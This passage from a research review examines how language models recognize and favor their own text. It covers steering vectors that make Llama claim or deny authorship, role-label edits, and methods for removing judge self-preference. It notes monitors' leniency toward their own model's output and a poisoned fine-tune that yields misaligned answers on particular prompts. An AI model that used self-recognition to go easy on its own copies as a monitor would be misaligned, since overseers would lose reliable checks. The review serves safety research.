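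The training affected more than GPT-3.5's choice of digits. When the model saw one XSUM summary at a time and answered yes or no, its recognition score against human summaries fell from 0.58 to 0.50 after training. But training it to answer "1" every time had the same effect, so any training in which the right answer is unrelated to the text might lower recognition scores as much.

Llama 2 responded differently. Random answers raised both its recognition and its preference scores.

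| Llama 2's training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random digits, XSUM articles | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random digits, CNN articles | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

These figures deserve little weight. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the XSUM-trained version's preference on 99.8% of CNN pairs, which makes a score of 0.75 almost impossible. An error in the scoring seems more likely, as with some of Llama 2's other results in this study.

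Even a clear drop in the self-preference score might only mean that training had damaged the model's ability to judge. GPT-3.5's score of 0.50 is what an impartial judge would get on evenly matched summaries, but a judge that had stopped comparing the summaries would get it too. An experiment that trains a model to recognize its own text less would therefore have to show that the model can still tell a good answer from a bad one when it wrote neither.

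## How can steering make a model claim or deny that it wrote a text?

Ackerman and Panickssery could make the chat version of Llama 3 8B claim or deny having written almost any text by using a single steering vector. Their experiments suggest that the vector affects the model's answer much more than it affects what the model detects in the text.

### What Llama could recognize before steering

Llama wrote single-sentence summaries of XSUM articles, highlights of CNN articles, answers based on Wikipedia articles from a collection called Dolly, and continuations of passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. Each text was paired with a human-written one, and there were at least 1,000 pairs of each kind.

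In the pairwise format, Llama picked its own text over the human one more often than chance in all four collections, and over other models' texts in all but the continuations. Length helped, because Llama tended to claim the longer text and its news summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, Llama could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own from other chat models'. *Style, Not Self* (2026), which attributes models' success at identifying who wrote a piece of code to surface cues, cites this result alongside other findings that cast doubt on self-recognition.

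Length can be a legitimate cue for recognizing one's own text. The base version of Llama also used length, but it identified the shorter text as its own, and so did worse on untrimmed news summaries than on trimmed ones. The chat version correctly identified the longer text as its own, which Ackerman and Panickssery take as a sign that it has some information about how it writes. That may be right, but a model with only the general information that chatbots tend to write at length would have done the same.

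The researchers also showed Llama one text at a time and counted how often it was more likely to answer "Yes" after its own text than after the human counterpart. Guessing gives 50%. A general tendency to answer yes or no doesn't affect this score. A score of 61% means that "Yes" was more probable after Llama's own text in 61% of the pairs, not that 61% of its answers were right.

| Texts | Chat version | Chat version, shown only the text | Base version |
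|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 40.6% | 50.3% |
| CNN highlights | 57.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| Dolly answers | 52.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 65.6% | 48.5% |

Llama could recognize its own text, but only weakly, and on Dolly its results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On XSUM, it did worse than chance unless it could also see the article and the instructions, so it was probably considering how it would have summarized the article. The longer continuations contained enough evidence without that context.

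Llama's confidence about authorship was nearly unrelated to perplexity, with a correlation of at most 0.16 in any comparison, so it was not simply claiming whatever text it found predictable. That strategy would have worked almost every time, because Llama's own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs. A judge could still give higher scores to familiar wording, as the perplexity explanation of self-preference holds, without using familiarity to decide who wrote the text.

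### Building the vector from 290 pairs

To build the vector, Ackerman and Panickssery started with 734 pairs of texts, each with one text by Llama and one by a human, where Llama had confidently and correctly said whether it wrote each text. They then asked Llama about the texts again with multiple-choice questions. The wording of the options varied, with phrases such as "Me" or "I wrote it", and the option for Llama was sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". Llama answered about 68% of these questions correctly. They kept the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts.

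They then recorded the residual stream just before Llama gave its answer. For a given layer, let hᵢ(own) and hᵢ(human) be the activity after Llama has read the two texts in pair i. The mean difference is

v = (1/290) Σ [hᵢ(own) − hᵢ(human)].

This difference might partly reflect the words Llama was about to say. To reduce that problem, the researchers gave Llama simple prompts that told it to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" and "Someone". The differences in activity between these prompts gave them a direction for the answer words, n, which they scaled to length 1. They removed the part of v that lay along n and scaled the rest:

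v′ = v − (v·n)n, and u = v′/‖v′‖.

Here v·n is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and ‖v′‖ is the length of v′. The vector u is the finished steering vector. Researchers can use it in two ways:

- adding or subtracting it with strength α: h → h + αu, or h → h − αu
- projecting it out: h → h − (h·u)u

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of Llama's 4,096. If the average activity is (8, 3) for Llama's own texts and (1, 2) for human texts, the difference is v = (7, 1). Let the answer-word direction be n = (0.8, −0.6). Then v·n = 5.6 − 0.6 = 5, so v′ = (7, 1) − 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4). Dividing v′ by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a new text produces the activity (2, 1).

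| Edit | New activity | Amount along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add 4u | (4.4, 4.2) | 6 |
| Subtract 4u | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| Project out u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Suppose the model claims to have written any text with a value above 0 along the direction u. If one text has a value of 2 and a human text has −1, the model claims the first and denies the second. Adding 4u raises the values to 6 and 3, so the model claims both texts, even though the gap between them is still 3. Steering can therefore change the model's answer without removing the evidence that distinguishes the texts. Projecting out u sets both values to 0, which removes any evidence along u, though the texts may still differ along other directions.

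The researchers kept only pairs that Llama answered correctly, so every text it had written was also one it was about to claim. The vector, which is the average difference across these pairs, therefore mixes being the author with claiming to be the author. Comparing human texts that Llama wrongly claimed with human texts that it correctly denied would isolate the claim.

The vector seems to have some connection with the idea of self. In one direction, it makes words such as "my", "I" and "match" more likely, and in the other, "their", "different" and "other". Vectors from the three summary and answer collections pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Their similarity to the vector from the continuations was only about 0.5, so the vector depends partly on the kind of text.

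### Steering the answer

Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16 of Llama's 32, with strengths of 3 to 6. In that range, adding the vector made Llama claim essentially 100% of texts and subtracting it made Llama deny essentially 100%, whoever had written them. Steering also worked on answers to Quora questions, which the researchers had not used to build the vector. Earlier layers had little effect, and the effect fell off quickly after layer 16. Raising the strength further could weaken the effect. At layer 16 with a strength of 10, Llama claimed only about 80% of human texts, up from about 35% without steering, and at very high strengths it produced gibberish.

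A vector that only made Llama more agreeable could produce the same claims. To check this, the researchers steered Llama on an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognizing people's names. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, but subtracting it at a high strength had a modest effect. They suggest the vector runs from "self" to "not self", so its negative end overlaps with negation in general.

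Steering also changed Llama's free-form answers. Before steering, Llama guessed that a journalist had written a news report about election lawsuits. After steering, it claimed to have written the report itself. It also claimed to be Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot made by Tesla, so the vector affects more than claims of authorship. Some of the answer-word problem remained. When asked for the Roman numeral for one, the steered model preferred option A even when that option was the wrong answer, V.

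The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. This is roughly the difference between what post-training encourages and discourages. It fits G.'s finding that a chat model recognizes the assistant character more readily than everything its weights have produced.

Projecting the vector out is a better test of whether Llama uses it when nobody is steering. Doing this at layer 16, just before the answer, reduced claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%, again regardless of who wrote them. It had no effect on the unrelated tasks or on the base version. Projecting it out after layer 16 made no difference, which suggests that the answer was already determined by then.

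It is not obvious why setting the activity along this direction to zero makes Llama deny that it wrote a text. If this only removed information Llama uses to tell texts apart, Llama might just as easily claim more of them. Perhaps the activity is normally above zero, so a value of zero pushes Llama toward answering that someone else wrote the text. Replacing the activity with its average over many texts, instead of zero, would show how much of the drop in claimed texts comes from lost information.

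Complete control over the answer doesn't show that a vector represents authorship either. G. gained almost as much control over Llama 3.1 70B with a direction that tracked how uncertain the model was about its next word, built without any information about who had written what. Before steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 that it had written its own summaries and 0.16 that it had written human ones. Steering toward low uncertainty raised both to about 0.99, and steering toward high uncertainty lowered both to about 0.05. Chat models tend to be more certain when reading their own text, so this direction may overlap with something they use to recognize it. But both kinds of summary got the same score, so steering overrode the model's ability to tell them apart.

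### Steering the text instead of the answer

Ackerman and Panickssery then changed how Llama processed the text it was judging, without steering its answer. They added the layer-16 vector to every token (a word or word fragment) of the text, at every layer, or subtracted it. When Llama judged a single text, adding the vector made it claim authorship more often, and subtracting it made it do so less often. When Llama had to choose which of two texts it had written, they could make it switch its choice.

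The result for pairs is the best evidence that the vector affects more than the final wording. Llama only had to answer "1" or "2", so a general push toward words like "me" could not have favored either text. Llama must have treated the altered text differently from the other one.

Removing the vector from the text did much less. The researchers projected it out of the text's tokens and counted how often Llama became less confident in the correct answer. If the edit had no effect, this would happen in about 50% of trials. It happened in 55.6% of trials with single continuations and 58.1% with single Quora answers. With pairs, the figures were 52.9% for continuations, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and 55.9% for Quora answers. The counts don't show how much Llama's confidence fell, so many of the drops may have been tiny.

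This asymmetry matters for anyone hoping to remove self-recognition with a single vector. Adding the vector gives a text a strong cue that it didn't have before, but projecting it out removes only one cue, and Llama evidently relied mostly on others. The vector's activity without steering also suggests this. Llama was more likely to claim continuations that activated the vector more, but the correlation was only about 0.11 for its own texts and about the same for human ones, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The vector, derived from a few hundred short texts, does not capture every sign of authorship, and the researchers did not expect it to.

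The asymmetry also affects the vector's proposed uses. One is to add the vector to the model's real replies and subtract it from everything a user supplies, so that the model wouldn't mistake a planted reply for its own. This relies on steering, which worked well. Another is to treat the vector's activity without steering as a warning that the model believes someone else is speaking, but with correlations this weak, the warnings would often be wrong.

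G. found an even larger difference between steering the text and steering the prompt before it. Applying the uncertainty direction only to the part of the prompt before the summary raised the probability of claiming a human summary from 0.16 to 0.71. Applying it only to the summary never led the model to claim human text, and lowered the probability of claiming its own summaries to about 0.06 whichever way G. steered. Steering the earlier part of the prompt seems to have changed how readily the model would answer "me" before it read the summary, while steering the summary only made it harder to recognize.

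A more specific edit can change whether a model accepts a word as its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about it afterwards, Claude usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence, Claude often said it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Adding a vector for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the forced answer. The edit therefore worked by making it appear to the model that it had already intended to say the word.

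None of these edits made a model better at recognizing its own text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the Llama vector in *Cognitive Surgery* and propose an edit that depends on the text. A calculation on the model's final-layer activity first classifies the text as the model's own or not, and the edit then pushes the model toward the matching answer. Average accuracy on single texts rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen3 8B and from 49% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the added calculation recognizes the text, and the model only reports the result. The gain is therefore evidence that the activity contains information about authorship, but not that the model has learned to use it.

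Ackerman and Panickssery never asked the steered model which text was better, so their results can't show whether a judge that denies writing a text would also stop favoring it. Vectors built from judges' preferences test this more directly.

### The same words under a different label

In an ordinary conversation, a chat model can tell what it wrote without recognizing its style, because the software labels each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system (which supplies background instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied how 25 open models from 14 developers use these labels.

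The researchers wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as the contents of a page in a ledger, and placed each one in all three kinds of message. When a model said it had written the text in an assistant message, its answer fit the conversation, even though the researchers had composed the text. Identifying a text's author from the kind of message it appears in is a different ability from the one in the Llama experiments, and it wouldn't help a judge recognize a copy's text quoted in a user message.

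The researchers first tested whether models represent their own messages differently from everyone else's, a difference they call the self-index. For each text and layer, they measured the distances between the assistant (A), user (U) and system (S) versions in the residual stream, and calculated

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS)/2].

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and the other two distances are named the same way. If D_US is 2 and the others are both 8, dividing D_US by the average of the others gives an R_A of 0.25. The same calculation for the user or system version gives 8/5 = 1.6. The low R_A means that the assistant version is farther from the other two than they are from each other. A layer counted as carrying the self-index if R_A was the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the 75 held-out test texts. A model counted as having a self-index if at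 least one layer after the first third carried it.

Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index, and all seven models that recognized their own messages when asked who had written them were among those thirteen. If having a self-index and recognizing messages were unrelated, the probability of this would be about 0.004. But the standard for recognition was low, since a model passed if it claimed assistant messages at least 10 percentage points more often than user or system messages. EXAONE 4.0.1 32B passed by claiming 17% of assistant messages and 5% of the others, while Qwen3.8 27B claimed 96% of assistant messages and none of the others when it reasoned before answering.

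### Swapping the label's trace

To test whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it in six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then gave one version the other's values along those directions:

x → x + Σₖ (y·bₖ − x·bₖ)bₖ, for k = 1 to 8.

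Here x is the activity to edit, y is the activity for the same text under the other label, and b₁ to b₈ are the eight directions. In the two-number example, suppose the assistant version is (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the user version has a component of −1. The edit moves the assistant version by −3 along that direction, to (0.2, −1.4). Unlike projecting out, this edit uses a component that the model produces for the same text under the other label.

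Removal gives the user values to an assistant message, and installation gives the assistant values to a user message. The table shows how often the models claimed to have written each kind of message before the edits, and how much of the gap between those two rates each edit closed. A figure above 100% means the edit overshot. Random directions are the control for removal.

| Model | Claims assistant message | Claims user message | Removal | Installation | Removal, random directions |
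|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo V2.6 Distill 9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Steering to remove the claims almost eliminated them in every case, leaving at most 7%. Steering to install them was less consistent and barely worked on GLM. The control with random directions is convincing for the Qwen and GPT-OSS models. In MiMo and EXAONE, which had small gaps to begin with, random directions closed about a third and a fifth of the gap, respectively.

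The edits didn't cause general confusion. Every model still answered at least 93% of questions correctly when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers. But the edits changed more than the answer about authorship. When the researchers fitted directions in the same way on the message alone, swapping the values removed 74% to 94% of the difference that the label made to the model's next-word predictions. This edit therefore affected how the models processed the text more than removing the Llama vector did, probably because a label has a simpler effect inside the model than a writing style does.

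Some of that trace may come from formatting. For Qwen3.8 27B, the software adds an empty reasoning section before an earlier assistant message but not before a user message. With reasoning turned off, the model relied mostly on this section to recognize its own messages. When the researchers removed it, the probability the model gave to having written an assistant message fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning turned on, the model still claimed 63% of assistant messages after the removal. Hiding the extra formatting from the GPT-OSS models had a smaller effect, reducing claims from 77% to 61% in the 20B model and from 97% to 94% in the 120B model.

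### A game that never asks about authorship

Li and colleagues also tested whether the edits change what models do when nobody mentions authorship. They used a guessing game in which one player (the setter) thinks of a number and the other tries to guess it. A message in the conversation announces that its writer is the setter, and the model has to work out its own role from the message's label. If the message carries the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it carries the user label, the model should guess a number.

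The researchers used two versions of the instructions and set a rule in advance for which models to include. MiMo and EXAONE failed it because they acted as the setter almost regardless of the label. GPT-OSS 120B passed with only one version of the instructions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model acted as the setter. Where there are two figures, each is for one version of the instructions.

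| Model | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 0 and 0 | +5 and +25 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | −41 and −4 | 0 and 0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −53 and −36 | +56 and +72 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −100 | +20 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | −8 and 0 | +52 and +66 |

Thirteen of the 18 edits changed the model's role as predicted, five had no effect, and none had the opposite effect. Random directions changed the figures by at most 2 points. The self-index therefore affects more than the model's answers to questions about authorship, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models and even between two versions of the instructions that differ by one sentence.

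If the self-index causes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in monitors, removing the self-index should reduce that leniency. Li and colleagues didn't test whether removing it affects monitors' judgments or any other judgment of quality or safety.

The results for Qwen3.8 27B without reasoning are a reason not to rely on what a model says about authorship, because the model kept acting on information that it no longer reported. Removing the eight directions almost completely stopped it from claiming its own messages, but didn't change its role in any of the games. Qwen may have read its role from the label itself, which the edit leaves untouched, or it may have used traces of the label outside the eight directions.

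## Can steering remove self-preference?

Steering can stop a judge from wrongly choosing its own text, but in the main experiment on this, it also stopped the judge from choosing its own text when that was the right choice. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each write one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles, then asked Llama which summary in each pair it preferred.

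To decide which summary was really better, they used a method from *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and took the majority vote of three models from other developers: Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked about every pair in both orders and dropped pairs where the order changed the answer. The remaining verdicts fall into three groups:

- harmful self-preference: Llama chose its own summary and the outside judges chose GPT-3.5's
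- justified self-preference: Llama and the outside judges both chose Llama's summary
- justified preference for the other text: they both chose GPT-3.5's summary

The researchers left out a fourth possibility, in which Llama wrongly chooses GPT-3.5's summary, so we can't tell from their results whether steering corrects or worsens that kind of mistake.

Llama showed little self-preference to remove when the prompt did not identify who wrote each summary. Barzdukas and colleagues report that Llama gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.52, while the outside judges' average was 0.48. When the prompt labeled the summaries as "your response" and "other model's response", Llama's average rose to 0.72. The labels may not account for all of this increase, because one version of the prompt also instructed Llama to consider its own writing preferences.

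### Two ways to build the vector

The first vector is a difference of averages, like the self-recognition vector, but the researchers sorted the examples by Llama's verdict instead of by author. They subtracted Llama's average activity on biased verdicts from its average activity on unbiased ones. Because biased verdicts always favor Llama's own summary and unbiased ones may favor either, the difference may contain a general push toward the summary Llama didn't write.

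For the second vector, they froze Llama's weights and adjusted the vector itself, in 20 small steps, to lower the loss

−ln P(GPT-3.5's summary) − ln(1 − P(Llama's summary)).

If Llama gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 and GPT-3.5's a probability of 0.1, the loss is 4.6. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is 0.2. The examples were the 20% of harmful cases in which Llama was most confident in its own summary, so the right answer was always GPT-3.5's summary, and the procedure doesn't reward Llama for choosing its own summary when that summary is better.

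The researchers compared both vectors with direct preference optimization, a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer was the outside judges' verdict, y₊, and the rejected answer was the opposite verdict, y₋. The standard loss is

−ln σ(β[ln(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is the probability from the model in training, π₀ is the probability from the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. The loss falls as the model shifts probability toward the outside judges' verdict. Unlike the optimized vector, this training used all three groups of cases, so it also rewarded Llama for keeping its correct verdicts.

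### What the steered judge got right

The table shows how many of Llama's verdicts each method reversed. The last column shows how many verdicts would match those of the outside judges if each group had 100 cases.

| Method | Harmful self-preference | Justified self-preference | Justified preference for GPT-3.5 | Right out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Contrastive vector, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
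| Contrastive vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| Preference optimization | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |

With authors hidden, the contrastive vector corrects 97 of the 100 harmful verdicts but preserves only 13 of the justified self-preferences and 77 of the justified preferences for GPT-3.5. The total, 187 correct verdicts, is lower than without steering. The optimized vector gives the same number of correct verdicts as no steering, and preference optimization gives 30 more.

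The table omits two published results because they are probably mislabeled. A written reminder about self-preference corrected none of the harmful verdicts. If its other figures were also reversals, it would have overturned 100% of the justified self-preferences and 88% of the justified preferences for GPT-3.5. Those figures make more sense as the shares of verdicts that the reminder did not change. The results for the optimized vector with authors labeled show a similar pattern (23%, 78% and 83%).

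A judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would also get 200 of these 300 cases right. The judge steered with the contrastive vector nearly does this. With authors hidden, it chooses its own summary in 13 of the 100 cases where that summary is better and in 26 of the 200 cases where GPT-3.5's is better. Both rates are 13%, so on this mix of cases its choice is unrelated to which summary is better.

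With the optimized vector, Llama still chooses its own summary twice as often when that summary is better (53%) as when it is not (26.5%), so it retains some judgment. But the vector also reverses about half of the verdicts in both justified groups, about as many as random guessing would.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions in the residual stream, or a nonlinear pattern. That may be so, but a single direction could also explain the contrastive vector's results. If one direction controls how much Llama favors its own text, pushing hard enough along it will reverse most of Llama's choices of its own text, whether those choices were right or wrong. Barzdukas and colleagues also suspect that Llama's sensitivity to the order of the summaries interfered with the contrastive vector, and they recommend having Llama score texts one at a time.

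### Real proportions and human verdicts

Real verdicts fall unevenly into three groups. People reviewed 283 of the outside judges' decisions and agreed with 80.2% of them overall. They agreed with 84.7% of the decisions labeled justified self-preference, 90.5% of those labeled justified preference for GPT-3.5, and 43.8% of those labeled harmful self-preference. For the overall rate to be 80.2%, harmful self-preference must make up roughly 11% to 22% of the 283 cases.

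If harmful self-preference accounts for 20 of 100 verdicts, the optimized vector would correct about 19 verdicts and spoil about 39. Preference optimization would correct about 10 and spoil 6 to 9. The vector would correct more verdicts than it spoils only if harmful self-preference accounts for more than about a third of them, which seems unlikely for this judge.

The figure of 43.8% is a bigger problem, because it means that people sided with Llama in most of the cases that the outside judges called harmful. This is partly to be expected, since Llama and the outside judges disagreed on every case in the group, so it contains a disproportionate share of close calls and mistakes by the outside judges. Even so, reversing 97% of these verdicts may do more harm than good.

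Suppose each method reverses right and wrong verdicts within a group at the same rate, with people's verdicts as the standard. The judge would then be right about 231 times in 300 without steering, 211 with preference optimization, 146 with the optimized vector and 140 with the contrastive vector when authors are hidden. The assumption probably underestimates preference optimization, which may correct the clearest mistakes first. Even so, probably none of these methods made Llama a better judge by human standards.

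Preference optimization still looks more promising than either vector, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers used all the examples to train Llama this way and describe no separate test set, so it may have memorized some verdicts. Preference optimization also used examples of correct verdicts to preserve, which the optimized vector did not have. Optimizing a vector on all three groups of examples and testing it on new articles would show whether steering itself or the choice of examples explains the weaker results.

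### Preference vectors and recognition

These vectors come from Llama's preferences, and nobody asked the steered model which summary it had written. The experiment therefore can't show that blocking recognition removes self-preference. If anything, it shows that recognition can occur without self-preference. In the version with labels, the prompt identified Llama's own summary, and the contrastive vector still made Llama reject it almost every time.

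Ackerman and Panickssery, by contrast, steered recognition but did not measure preference. No published experiment seems to steer one and measure the other.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) comes close to testing this kind of steering. The researchers used prompts to change the models' identities, for example by telling GPT that it was Gemini, and report that preference followed the assigned identity. But they didn't steer the models by any means other than the prompt, and they measured favorable associations with the models' names, not judgments of text.

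The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could build both vectors in the same Llama model, steer with each, and ask the model both who wrote a text and how good it is. They could also compare the vectors directly. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.2 would suggest that the two vectors have something in common. That similarity might only reflect a shared tendency to answer "1" or "me", so researchers would first have to remove the directions for the answer words.

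Both kinds of vector worked best at around layers 14 to 16, but this is weak evidence of a link because other biases respond to steering in nearby layers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven cues that shouldn't affect a judge's score, including a label such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. They built steering directions from cases where a cue had clearly moved the score, and the best layers ranged from 15 to 31.

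Adding these directions reproduced the biased scores on answers without the cue, and subtracting them restored normal scores on answers with it. Random directions of the same strength had about a tenth of the effect. *Breaking the Mirror* lacks this control. Xu and colleagues also limited the steering strength so that the judge still gave valid scores and ranked the answers in much the same order. That limit could prevent the kind of damage steering did to Llama's verdicts.

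However, the labels in this study refer to a famous or outdated model, not the judge itself. The researchers also tested the correction on answers known to have lost points because of a cue, but in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which scores are biased. The directions may be more practical as a warning. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a simple classifier based on them predicted which scores would drop with an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for one based on the text. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen case where the score drops above one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.) A developer could send only the suspicious cases to another judge.

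### Changing the question instead of the model

A judge may also show less self-preference if it has to answer more specific questions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first measured the bias in 20 models, using the models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

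For these pairs, they measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often the same judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. The difference was +30.7 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, and −22.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The subtraction removes general habits of judging, but it can count decisiveness as bias. For example, a judge that chooses its own answer in both orders 45% of the time and the other answer in both orders 45% of the time has no self-preference. But if it is less decisive about other models' answers and chooses each in both orders only 35% of the time, its measured bias is +10 points (45 − 35).

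Llama 3.1 8B, the judge in *Breaking the Mirror*, scored −6 points. It chose its own answer in both orders only 2% of the time, compared with 8% for other models' answers. The 8% figure implies that its choice between two other models' answers depended on their order about five times in six. This dependence on order made Llama an awkward choice for an experiment on removing self-preference.

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favored their own answers. The judge picked the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway all five comparisons than a single overall judgment.

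The bias fell by an average of 31.5%, but LongCat's 69.9% drop accounts for most of that. The other three must have averaged a drop of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before answering didn't reliably reduce the bias and sometimes slightly increased it.

The five questions didn't make the judges noticeably worse at picking the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Those are easy cases, though, and the judges could still have done worse on closer ones. Yang and colleagues didn't ask the judges who had written the answers, so it is unclear whether the judges' ability to recognize their own text changed too.

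### Training and calibration against bias

Training could target the bias more directly than changing the prompt. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds misleading cues to pairs of answers whose correct ranking is known, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the judge for ranking them correctly despite the cues. To apply this to self-preference, a developer could put true and false authorship labels on the answers. That should teach the judge to ignore the labels, but the judge might still favor its own style when answers are unlabeled.

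Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a program that learns from human choices where a judge tends to be overconfident, including on answers from the judge's own model family. It measures bias as the gap between the judge's confidence and how often people agree with the judge, calculated separately for each kind of case and level of confidence.

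Suppose a judge gives its own family's answers a 0.55 probability of being better in cases where people prefer them only 45% of the time. The correction lowers 0.55 to 0.45, which reverses the verdict. If the judge gives 0.90 where people prefer the answer 80% of the time, the correction lowers it to 0.80 and the verdict stays the same. The method reduced bias and improved accuracy on five sets of human preferences. It needs human verdicts to learn from, and it doesn't change the judge's internal activity.

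## Does suppression remove the ability or hide it?

Suppression probably hides self-recognition more often than it removes it, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment: studies of authorship signals in models that still have the ability, and attempts to remove other abilities and habits. Four results together would show that a model had really lost self-recognition:

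- It can't recognize its own text however anyone asks, including in new formats and when it plays a different character.
- A probe trained on its internal activity finds no authorship signal.
- Its behavior in tasks that never mention authorship no longer depends on whether it wrote the text.
- Teaching it to recognize its text again takes as long as teaching a model that never could.

Identity-confusion training aims at much less than this, since it changes only the answers to one kind of authorship question.

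### New questions and new characters

A model can fail an authorship question in one role and answer it correctly in another. G. had Llama 3.1 70B summarize 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a pirate, a dragon and a librarian. The model then read the summaries as each character in turn, and as the ordinary assistant, and gave the probability that it had written them. On average, characters gave their own summaries a probability of 0.78, and no other character gave a set of summaries a higher probability than its author did. But the assistant denied writing the pirate's summaries. A developer who asked only the assistant would have concluded that the model couldn't recognize them.

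The characters also made lopsided mistakes. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. To find out what the characters were going by, G. measured how uncertain the model was about each next word as it read. For the more theatrical characters, the best predictor of a claim was

advantage = (uncertainty as the assistant) − (uncertainty as the character),

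with both averaged over the same text. If the assistant's uncertainty is 2.0 and the pirate's is 1.2, the advantage is 0.8 and the pirate will probably claim the text. This can't explain the assistant's own claims, because its advantage over itself is always zero. Training that stops the assistant from recognizing its text might therefore leave the other characters' recognition intact. That is a guess from correlations in one model, and a rule based on them predicted the claims of characters left out of the fit only moderately well (r = 0.47).

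The wording of the question also matters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open models and their base versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. With the main prompt, the final model did worse than its base version in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 showed a decline with all three prompts. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt reliably improved 8 of 11 results on short chat messages. Adding examples would also be an easy way to test whether a suppressed model still has the ability, but an improvement would be ambiguous because the examples might teach the model new cues instead of uncovering ones it already had.

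Some failures may come from reluctance rather than inability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspection exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse did better.

Particular prompts can also bring back suppressed behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behavior look acceptable. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime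 industry.

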